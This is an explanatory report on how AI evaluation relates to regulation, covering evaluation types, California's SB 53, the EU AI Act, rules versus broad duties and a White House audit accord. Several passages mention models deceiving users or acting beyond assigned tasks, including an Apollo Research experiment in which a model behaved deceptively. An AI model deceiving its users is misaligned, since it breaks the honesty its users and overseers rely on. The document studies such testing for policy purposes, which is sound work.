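# Technical Evaluation and AI Regulation: Are Rules Written Without Technical Grounding Vague or Onerous, and How Should Evaluators and Regulators Work Together?

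## What evaluators and regulators do, and where their work meets

AI regulation is the body of laws and official rules on how companies may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It increasingly relies on AI evaluation, the systematic measurement of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does under given conditions. California and the European Union, for example, require developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test those models or disclose how they assess the dangers. The people who write such laws are seldom the people who run the tests. Critics often conclude that rules written without technical knowledge will be either too vague to apply or too costly to obey. Judging that claim requires knowing what evaluators and regulators do and where they need each other.

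An evaluator is a person or body that designs, runs or interprets evaluations. Many evaluators work for the companies whose models they test. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide outside those companies. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make, apply or enforce rules. Legislators, who pass the statutes that give regulators this power, are a separate group.

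A government can employ evaluators without making them regulators. Britain did this in November 2023, when it set up the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) to test advanced models. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

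### Three kinds of evaluation

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and warned that they therefore expect different things from the same exercise. It helps to sort evaluations by what they measure.

A capability evaluation measures the best performance that testers can get from a system. One common format, which appears in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model can find it. Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with careful prompts, software tools or extra training. Later users may find techniques that the testers missed, so a poor score does not prove that the model lacks the skill.

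A tendency evaluation measures how often a system behaves in a certain way across different settings, such as lying to its user or doing things that nobody assigned to it. Apollo Research, a start-up that specialises in testing for deception, calls such tendencies "propensities". In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, it recommended running each experiment many times and averaging over prompts that say the same thing in different words, because wording alone can have a surprisingly large effect. Estimating how often a model would deceive takes repeated trials in varied settings, because a single transcript of deception proves only that the model is capable of it.

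The third kind examines the company's safety practices. Evaluators read governance records, interview staff and check security controls, somewhat as financial auditors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of models cannot replace this work. A test of the public product would not reveal that a company uses a dangerous model only internally, or guards it so poorly that someone could steal it.

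The sorting matters for law because different legal requirements need different evidence. A limit on a model's hacking skill requires a capability evaluation, a ban on deceiving users a tendency evaluation, and a duty to take reasonable care a close look at how the company works. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Evaluators also choose how widely to look. Bogen describes a range from open exploration of possible harms to measurement against one defined metric. Open exploration is better for finding harms that nobody had thought to list, while a defined metric is better for forcing action, such as a mandatory repair or a ban on selling the product. A legislator who wants results that a court can use will lean towards the metric and so miss some harms.

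### From a named harm to a decision

Suppose a legislature fears that an AI model could help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon. Six steps separate that fear from any consequence for a company.

| Step | Who usually takes it | What sort of question it is |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Legislators, with expert advice | A choice about values, informed by technical evidence |
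| Write the duty | Legislators and regulators | Legal |
| Turn the duty into a test | Evaluators, companies, bodies that write technical standards | Technical, with choices about values inside it |
| Run the test | Evaluators | Technical |
| Interpret the result | Evaluators, then the company or regulator | Technical at first, then legal |
| Decide what follows | The company, a regulator or a court | Legal, and a choice about values |

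Naming this harm means passing over others. The company safety frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) surveys mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human control. They give less attention to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Experts can trace how each harm would come about, which the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling, and can give some estimate of its likelihood. But they cannot determine from the evidence which harm deserves a law first.

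California addressed this fear in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four obligations for certain developers: to publish a safety framework, to post a report before releasing a new model, to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and to report critical safety incidents. The act backs these obligations with civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. It also calls for transparency about how developers define and assess the thresholds at which a risk counts as catastrophic, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Much of the content therefore comes from the companies. Anthropic, for instance, promises in its framework to add stronger security, deployment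 controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy such weapons.

Nobody can measure "meaningfully assist" as it stands. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a process from political science for turning such a phrase into a number. The process starts with the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by the phrase. Someone narrows this to an explicit definition that links the concept to observable things. Someone then builds an instrument that fits the definition and uses it to take measurements. For the weapons example, the definition might be the extra success that untrained volunteers have on harmless stand-in tasks when they use the model instead of an internet search. The AI Security Institute runs comparisons of this sort and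 calls them human uplift studies. The instrument would consist of the tasks, the time limit, the rules for recruiting volunteers and the scheme for marking their answers.

Suppose that 20 of 100 volunteers finish the tasks with a search engine and 30 of 100 finish with the model (the numbers are invented), an uplift of ten percentage points. Testing more volunteers would make that figure more certain, but whether it counts as meaningful assistance depends on how much added danger a society will accept in return for a useful product. Wallach and colleagues want to separate the debate over the definition from the debate over the measuring instrument, so that policymakers and affected groups can join the first without the skills needed for the second. Evaluators and regulators most need each other when settling the definition and the cut-off. If no public official takes part, the evaluator in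 effect finishes writing the law. Bogen advises evaluators to decide what result would be worrying before the test begins, and the AI Security Institute aims to do the same with its own thresholds.

Running the test is the most purely technical step, though it also depends on time and money. The AI Security Institute tests in tiers, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two probing by hand. A full exercise with outside experts or volunteers can take several more weeks.

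Evaluators start interpreting a result by looking for other explanations. In an Apollo Research experiment, a model that had been given a scratchpad to write out its reasoning acted deceptively. The scratchpad might have nudged the model into playing a deceitful character, so the team repeated the experiment without it. Even careful work can leave doubt. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show their new models had crossed a danger threshold, so they applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Because the tests had not settled the question, the decision rested on a view about who should bear the risk of not knowing, and that view has to come from a law or a company policy.

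After a model is tested, someone has to decide what to do about the results. The four obligations that Mayer Brown lists only require companies to publish or report information, so they leave the decision to release a model with the company. Other systems could give that decision to a regulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the level of risk people accept may differ between regions. Two countries could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test result without either making a technical mistake.

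### Vague rules and onerous rules

A requirement is vague if two competent evaluators, given the same system and the same text, could reach opposite verdicts. An unreliable test can also cause opposite verdicts by giving the evaluators different scores, but if they agree on every score and still disagree about whether the company complied, the problem is in the text.

Vagueness in this sense differs from breadth. A broad duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care, states a general aim. As courts or regulators apply it over time, they may make its requirements specific enough that evaluators agree on them. A precise rule sets its requirements in advance, for example by naming a number or a test, but can still be vague if it leaves a key word undefined. "Run an uplift study on every new model" names a test, but two evaluators could disagree on whether an updated version of an old model counts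 as new.

A requirement is onerous if its burden is out of proportion to the harm it prevents. Several weeks of testing may be justified if it keeps a weapon out of someone's hands, while a two-page form is onerous if it prevents nothing. Politicians use the word more loosely. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence"*, these were to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in breach of the Constitution. There may be good reasons to object to such laws, but a law could fit either description and impose very little burden. Applying the stricter definition requires estimating both the burden and the harm prevented, and the harm prevented is hard to estimate for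 disasters that have not yet happened.

A rule can be vague, onerous, both or neither. An order to publish a paragraph on "responsible development" is vague but easy to follow. An order to repeat a full volunteer study after every minor software update is clear if it carefully defines "update", but it is probably onerous. An order to prove before release that a model "cannot cause serious harm" is both vague and onerous, because evaluators would disagree about what counts as proof and a company could spend without limit trying to produce it. A duty to report the computing power used in training, with a stated method of counting, is neither.

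### How evaluation became a policy instrument

In 2023 most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Governments began to change that the same year. Britain founded its institute, and President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results with the US government, though Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in 2025, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government body test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, made safety testing mandatory for the most powerful models, and California's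 act followed in 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to let officials examine their strongest models for as long as 30 days ahead of a wider release. Whether the order covers a model depends on its score on a classified benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026).

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, an internal team to check that the controls work, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports.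 Each also promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This last promise marks a change in the White House's position. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026), reports that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to do such reviews, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

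The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the text allows that legislators may later turn it into law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. This matters for evaluators who already depend on the companies for access. On 3 December the signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The company under audit will write those standards, and the auditor could start work a month before they exist. The signatories set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

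Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". One competent auditor could take this to mean that the controls work as the company designed them, and pass a company whose filters meet a weak specification. Another could take it to mean that the controls prevent harm, and fail the same company on the same evidence.

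## The case that rules need technical grounding first

A legislator who wants to stop AI models from helping people build weapons has to tell companies what to do. To write a precise instruction, the legislator must know which measurements track the danger and what each one costs. Drafters who lack this knowledge can state the aim and leave the content open, for instance by requiring companies to prevent "unreasonable risk". The rule is then vague, because evaluators have no basis in the text for preferring one method to another. Their other option is to demand every test and document that might help. That rule is clear, but much of the work it requires may prevent no harm.

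Suppose there are ten plausible tests for a danger, each taking two weeks, and only two of them detect it, each in a different kind of model. An informed drafter would require those two, which take four weeks. An uninformed drafter who wants the same protection would have to require all ten, which take twenty. If the drafter instead picked two tests at random, the chance of including both useful ones would be 1 in 45, and the chance of missing both would be 28 in 45. A rule based on such a guess would be clear and quick to comply with but would probably do little, so a lack of technical knowledge can produce useless rules as well as vague or onerous ones.

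Several people with a stake in AI regulation have made versions of the argument that governments should find out what evaluators can measure before writing binding requirements. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, write that legislatures and regulators have a "technical deficit", meaning that they have difficulty quickly turning legal requirements into technical ones. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) warns that if a major accident comes before anyone has prepared good tests, governments may rush out rules that are "both stifling and ineffective". Neither source is neutral, because Clark co-founded Anthropic and the company would have to obey such rules, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, warns that the regulated firms hold nearly all the relevant expertise, which invites regulatory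 capture.

### A field that is "ready for law"

*We need a Science of Evals* (Apollo Research, 2024) uses the history of aviation to describe how a field develops technical grounding. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures, as in early twentieth-century aviation, when the main problem was getting planes to fly reliably. In a maturing field, companies, academics, auditors and policymakers informally agree on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo places aviation at this stage from about 1920 to 1950. A mature field has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence and agreed evaluation techniques, and everyone knows in advance what follows from a given result. Apollo calls such a field "ready for law" and thinks aviation reached this stage after about 1960.

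Apollo judged at the time that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still at an early stage. For example, it cited Anthropic's finding that relabelling multiple-choice answers from "(A)" to "(1)" could shift a model's score by about five percentage points. Under a law with a pass mark of 80%, the choice of label could decide whether a company may release its model. Apollo also expected companies to go to court over results that blocked a release, so the evidence would have to withstand legal challenge.

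The history of aviation supports a weaker conclusion than the phrase "ready for law" suggests. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than thirty years before the date Apollo gives for maturity, when engineers were still working out their methods. The legal duties may well have hurried the engineers along. The technical comparison is also imperfect, because an aircraft tester can show that a wing holds within a stated range of loads and temperatures, and pilots can then stay within it, whereas a capability evaluator can't list everything that users will try.

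Apollo Research recommended that lawmakers and researchers begin exchanging ideas before the science was finished, for example in workshops where academics and companies agree on basic terms. Researchers would learn what lawmakers need, and lawmakers would learn what the technology can do. Apollo's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) reports six months of such contacts, including with the EU's AI Office, Britain's institute and several US bodies. But in a later statement, *Our current governance efforts*, Apollo wrote that policymakers still had no common understanding of "loss of control" and no comparable metrics for it.

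*An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives an example of why engineers and policymakers need to inform each other. Suppose a law will apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Engineers can propose several ways of counting that power, each of which would cover a different set of models. Policymakers may reply that they want to cover only a handful, and the engineers then revise the method. Without the engineers, the policymakers might not have realised that the counting method affects how many models the law covers.

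### What the legal texts took for granted

In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Soder and colleagues looked for government requirements that existing techniques could not yet meet. They read the EU's AI Act, two US documents (the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's 2023 executive order) and two Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. They sorted the technical requirements into four categories (data, computing power, models and outputs) and compared each requirement with the best available techniques. In every category, they found requirements that depended on tools that were underdeveloped or did not exist.

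Reuel and colleagues give bias in data sets as an example. A recital of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, calls for data with "appropriate statistical properties" and attention to possible biases. They object that there is no generally accepted way to turn fairness into a technical specification. Suppose a data set for training a hiring tool has records of 100 past applicants from each of two groups, with 60 people marked as suitable in the first group and 40 in the second. One evaluator notes that the second group's rate is only 67% of the first's, below the 80% warning line in a US employment guideline, and reports bias. Another checks the marks against how well people later did the job, finds them accurate, and reports no bias. Both evaluators can be competent, and better measurement would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about what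 fairness requires.

The second example concerns training runs. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then notify the European Commission. This requirement is fairly clear, and developers can estimate the figure from their own records. But it is hard to enforce, because regulators had no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model. One proposed remedy is chips that report or limit the computations they perform. Without such a tool, the rule depends heavily on companies reporting their own training runs. A rule can therefore lack technical grounding without being vague or onerous.

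The evidence on which gaps have closed since 2024 is patchy, but the gap in evaluation has narrowed. Reuel and colleagues cited a review which found that no evaluations existed for many risks, whereas the AI Security Institute now runs hacking challenges and human uplift studies. On training runs, a speaker at a 2025 event said in *Day 1 Opening Remarks* that engineers could build verifiable controls on secure boot, in which a computer checks each layer of software before running it. Secure boot is only a component, and a regulator would still need a working system. In April 2026, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), written by the organisers of a Washington conference for policymakers and researchers, still included the heading "Governing AI Requires Tools We Don't Yet Have". The fairness gap is different because research can show what each definition of fairness implies but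 not which one to adopt.

Reuel and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate gaps and did not count the requirements that engineers could already meet. Their survey therefore shows that governments in all three places relied on missing tools, but not how often they did so or whether the drafters knew the tools were missing.

The other half of their argument is about technical expertise in government. They cite US figures showing that less than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% into industry. They also point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, played a part in two fatal crashes. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration had not fully understood the software, and it escaped closer scrutiny because it was classed as low-risk. Aviation was by then a mature field on Apollo's timeline, with detailed rules and established tests. Technical knowledge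 at the drafting stage would not have been enough, because the mistake came when officials applied the rules to new software.

### Rules that engineers can follow but that miss the harm

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) offers a more detailed way to check a proposal before it becomes law. It considers technical feasibility, or whether engineers have an agreed way to implement the proposal, and institutional feasibility, or whether the executive branch has the capacity to develop the rule and make it work.

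Many politicians favoured watermarking as a way to identify AI output, but its technical feasibility is doubtful. A watermark in text is a statistical pattern. In one common design, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and makes the model favour words from one half. An ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 words from that half. If a passage contains 140, the odds of that happening by chance are below one in ten million. If someone then rewords the passage until only 110 remain, the detector becomes nearly useless, because about one ordinary text in eleven would score at least that high. A law that requires watermarks is vague if it doesn't say how much rewording they must survive, but if it requires them to survive any rewording, nobody knows how to comply. Guha and colleagues called reliable watermarking "heavily disputed" in 2023, especially for text,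 and Bucknall still described its technical foundations as shaky in 2025.

Institutional problems can defeat even a simple rule. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish lists of the AI systems they use, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Agencies also disagreed about what counted as AI, and the loose definition let them leave out important systems, such as Customs and Border Protection's facial scanning. A definition can also be too broad. New York City officials feared that a plan to oversee automated decisions would cover "every calculator and Excel document", which could overwhelm them with trivial systems.

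A rule can pass both checks and still fail to reduce the harm. Guha and colleagues call this regulatory mismatch, and one of their examples is the 80% guideline on hiring. Engineers can easily calculate whether a hiring tool meets the guideline, and many companies treat it as a target. They commonly meet it by deleting data that correlates with race or sex. If that data was also the best predictor of job performance, the tool becomes less accurate and arguably less fair. To avoid this, drafters need to know how companies will respond to the number, which a technical expert may not know either.

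Guha and colleagues also describe value conflict, where pursuing one goal undermines another even if everyone complies. To check a programme for racial bias, an agency needs to know people's race, but US privacy law pushes agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. When another executive order required agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered them. Technical advisers can point out such a trade-off, but their expertise cannot settle which goal should take priority.

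Technical grounding can also go out of date. In 2023 Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the risk of biological weapons, since many might only repeat what was already on the internet. Two years later, several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold. A legislator who had carefully followed the 2023 evidence would soon have needed to revise the law.

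Instead of writing a vague or onerous rule, a drafter who does not yet know what to require can require information first. Guha and colleagues recommend reporting of harmful incidents for this reason, and observe that disclosure rules take less expertise to write than detailed commands. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic, which he runs, supported California's SB 53 because its disclosures would give legislators evidence for more exact rules later. Disclosure only partly solves the problem, however. Officials need expertise to check what companies tell them, and the agency lists show that even a request for information can fail because of how a term is defined.

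### Whether ignorance is to blame

Readers can't tell from a badly drafted rule alone why it was badly drafted. The drafters may not have known what evaluators could measure, or they may have known that nobody could yet measure what the rule covers. They may also have understood the technical options but chosen vague wording because they couldn't agree on anything more precise. Expert advice helps in the first case and research may help in the second, but neither will resolve a political disagreement.

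Compromise is a common reason for vague laws. Legislators who disagree about what "safe" means can still agree on a bill that leaves the word undefined. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) surveyed 137 congressional staffers from both parties and both chambers about how Congress drafts laws. According to Jotwell, a legal review site, 99% gave the need for consensus as a reason for ambiguity in statutes. But 93% also cited the complexity of the issue, 92% a lack of time, and 91% a wish to leave decisions to agencies, which suggests that some ambiguity is deliberate and perhaps useful. Because more than 90% cited each of these reasons, the survey doesn't show which matters most. It also predates AI legislation.

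Vague wording in AI policy may not always come from a lack of technical expertise. Reuel and colleagues criticise the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for promising that people "should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems", since no robust method exists for showing that a model is harmless. But the document came from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which exists to give scientific advice. It was meant as a non-binding statement of principles, which explains the loose wording at least as well as a lack of expertise does.

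Uncertainty can also mislead people who know the technology well. Amodei reports that Anthropic met the same problem in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules for its own models. When the company fixed a list of safety requirements in advance, he writes, a very likely outcome was that unimportant ones would take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. He gives the 95% as an illustration, without a calculation, and a chief executive has reasons to dislike rigid rules. Still, his account suggests that putting experts in charge of drafting would not be enough. Anthropic could amend its policy when it learned more, which is much harder with a statute.

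Amodei now thinks that disclosure alone is no longer enough. He wants regulation modeled on aviation's, with mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government power to block releases. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), critics were likely to accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. His change of position exposes a weakness in the demand that technical grounding come first. Unless supporters of that demand say how much evidence is enough, opponents of any law can always ask for more, and harm may occur during the delay.

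A small experiment provides the most direct evidence that ignorance alone can cause bad drafting. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) paired a sociology student with a computer science student for ten weeks, each with academic advisers. Over seven weekly rounds, the sociology student drafted a policy requiring companies to explain their AI systems' decisions. The computer science student tried to comply with it, using systems such as one that detects breast cancer in ultrasound images, and often also tried to comply with a deliberately bad explanation to expose loopholes. Although the drafter faced no pressure from lobbyists or voters, the early drafts were sometimes too generic and sometimes too restrictive. They improved as the two students worked together, and by the seventh week the draft specified whom the explanations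 were for, set a reading level, and required concrete examples of good use and misuse.

The experiment had only one pair of students and no comparison student who drafted alone, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The seventh draft also had a serious gap, since it did not require companies to show that their explanations worked. One early problem never got a technical solution. The first draft required systems to indicate their "confidence", and the next required developers to disclose and justify their method for scoring it. The engineers could not tell which of several measures this meant, and some methods produce no meaningful score. The sociology student then tried "industry best practices", but he deleted the requirement after the engineers replied that the field had no agreed definition of those either.

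## The case that broad duties should come first

Some legal scholars and AI researchers agree that nobody can yet write good precise rules for advanced AI, but they want legislators to pass broad duties now and make them precise later. While legislators wait for mature tests, companies keep releasing models with no duty to look for dangers or report them, so the people who develop tests lack information that would help them improve the tests.

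### The price of precision

Much of the legal theory behind this view is older than the debate about AI. In the 1983 law article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver separated three qualities that people tend to confuse when they call a rule precise. A rule is transparent if everyone who uses it understands its words the same way, accessible if they can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

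Diver's main example was a US rule that barred commercial pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The age limit was transparent and accessible, but it grounded some safe pilots and let some unsafe younger ones fly. A ban on any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident would seem closer to the rule's aim, but officials would disagree about whom it covered. Diver also considered tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements, which might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit raises similar problems. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is unclear, while one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

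Legislators regulating AI have similar options. A threshold for computing power resembles the age limit, since it is easy to apply but will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A duty to take reasonable care resembles the ban on unreasonable risk. A full set of evaluations with a pass mark for each would resemble the tables, but evaluators do not yet know enough to specify the evaluations and pass marks.

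Diver also sketched a way to measure the three qualities. Researchers would give a series of hypothetical cases to people who must use a rule. How often their answers agree with each other would measure transparency, the opposite of vagueness. How often their answers match those the rule's author wanted would measure congruence, and how long they take would measure accessibility. If 19 of 20 evaluators agree that a model complies, the rule is not vague in that case, but it still fails if the legislator wanted to keep that model off the market.

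A more precise rule is not always better. According to Diver, precision affects how many people comply, how often the rule catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones, and what the rule costs to write and apply. Tax and workplace-safety agencies handle a great many cases through scattered staff, so they favour clear rules. Officials have more reason to keep a rule flexible when a wrong classification would have serious consequences. This favours broad duties for the most advanced AI, which few companies build and which could do great harm if a rule misses a dangerous model. But Diver also expected clear rules for offences that are easy to hide, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Companies can also hide what happens during AI development fairly easily, so at least the duties to keep records and report incidents should probably be precise.

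In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between specific rules and broad duties, which lawyers often call "standards", as a question of when to work out what the law requires. This can be done before people act or afterwards, when a court or regulator applies the law to a case. Doing it in advance takes more effort at the start but makes the law easier to apply each time, so it is worthwhile when the same question will come up many times.

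As an invented example, suppose a precise testing rule costs $10 million to research and write, and $0.2 million to apply to each new model. A broad duty costs $1 million to write and $1.1 million to apply to each model, because lawyers and evaluators must work out each time what it requires. The rule costs $9 million more at the start and saves $0.9 million per model, so the two options break even at ten models.

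| Models released before the rule is obsolete | Total cost of precise rule | Total cost of broad duty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $11.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 10 | $12 million | $12 million |
| 12 | $12.4 million | $14.2 million |

If companies release 12 models a year, the precise rule has to last ten months to break even. It saves $1.8 million if it lasts a year, but loses $3.6 million if a change in the technology makes it obsolete after six months.

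Better evaluation science could change the result. If it cut the cost of writing the rule to $5 million, the break-even point would fall to between four and five models, and the rule would be cheaper even if it lasted only six months, at $6.2 million against $7.6 million. This is the economic argument for starting with a broad duty and replacing it later. But the calculation leaves out harm. If an obsolete rule let one dangerous model through, or a court misjudged what reasonable care required, the damage could far exceed every figure in the table.

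### California lets companies write the plans

A legislature can also make companies supply the missing detail. Under management-based regulation, the law requires each company to study the dangers of its operations, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. US seafood processors, for example, must identify where hazards could arise in their production and write their own controls. This method uses the company's knowledge, which is usually better than the regulator's, but it lets the company decide how much to promise.

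California adopted this method on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The bill also included liability for developers, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts among its most controversial provisions. Another provision required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But in the bill as passed, the shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, so a developer would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

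Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that regulation needed a basis in "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a working group, which published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in the report that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, but they did not conclude that the state should wait. They counted historical cases and simulations as evidence alongside experiments, and recommended policies that would generate more evidence, including public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and reporting of harmful incidents. They summed up the approach as "trust but verify" and did not endorse any bill.

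In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the result much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Expert advice was one reason, but lawmakers also weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The working group had named third-party evaluation as a key instrument, but SB 53 omits the third-party audits that SB 1047 had included (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

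National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the terms of SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework and review it every year. They must also send risk assessments covering internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months. All covered developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

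The act sets precise deadlines and thresholds but leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Its binding sections contain no general duty of care, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the result as "a duty of care" that regulators and courts can evaluate. The introductory findings of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the binding sections require a large developer to make specific promises and keep them. If the company promises to run a particular test before every release, an evaluator can check whether it did, even though no legislator knew enough to require the test.

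Some of the precise parts are less precise than they look. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to define terms the act does not, such as "discover", which starts the 15-day clock. Suppose an engineer notices odd behaviour on 1 March, colleagues confirm an incident on 20 March, and the company reports it on 25 March. The report is on time if discovery means confirmation, but nine days late if it means the first sign. The guide also notes that in early 2026 the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was providing contact details instead.

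It is hard to judge how well the act works. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to tell, and the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a public case by early December. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed basic choices California had to make, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi's co-authors include Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group and has since joined Anthropic, so this largely favourable account does not come from outsiders.

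New York and Illinois have nevertheless passed similar laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This support shows that the approach is politically workable, but nobody has yet shown that it makes AI safer.

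### Laws that produce evidence

Prompted partly by Newsom's veto, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty may justify delaying the ban, but it makes the label more urgent because the label supplies information.

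Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering advanced models with the government, assessing their risks, monitoring them after release and reporting serious incidents. Another goal is for developers to document whether they have a procedure for shutting down systems under their control. SB 1047 went further and would have required them to be able to shut those systems down. Under the documentation goal, a developer with no procedure could comply by saying so, and officials would learn something they need to know before deciding whether to require one. According to the paper's table, by February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one, a government institute for AI. SB 53 has since given California its own versions of several, including incident reports and whistleblower protections.

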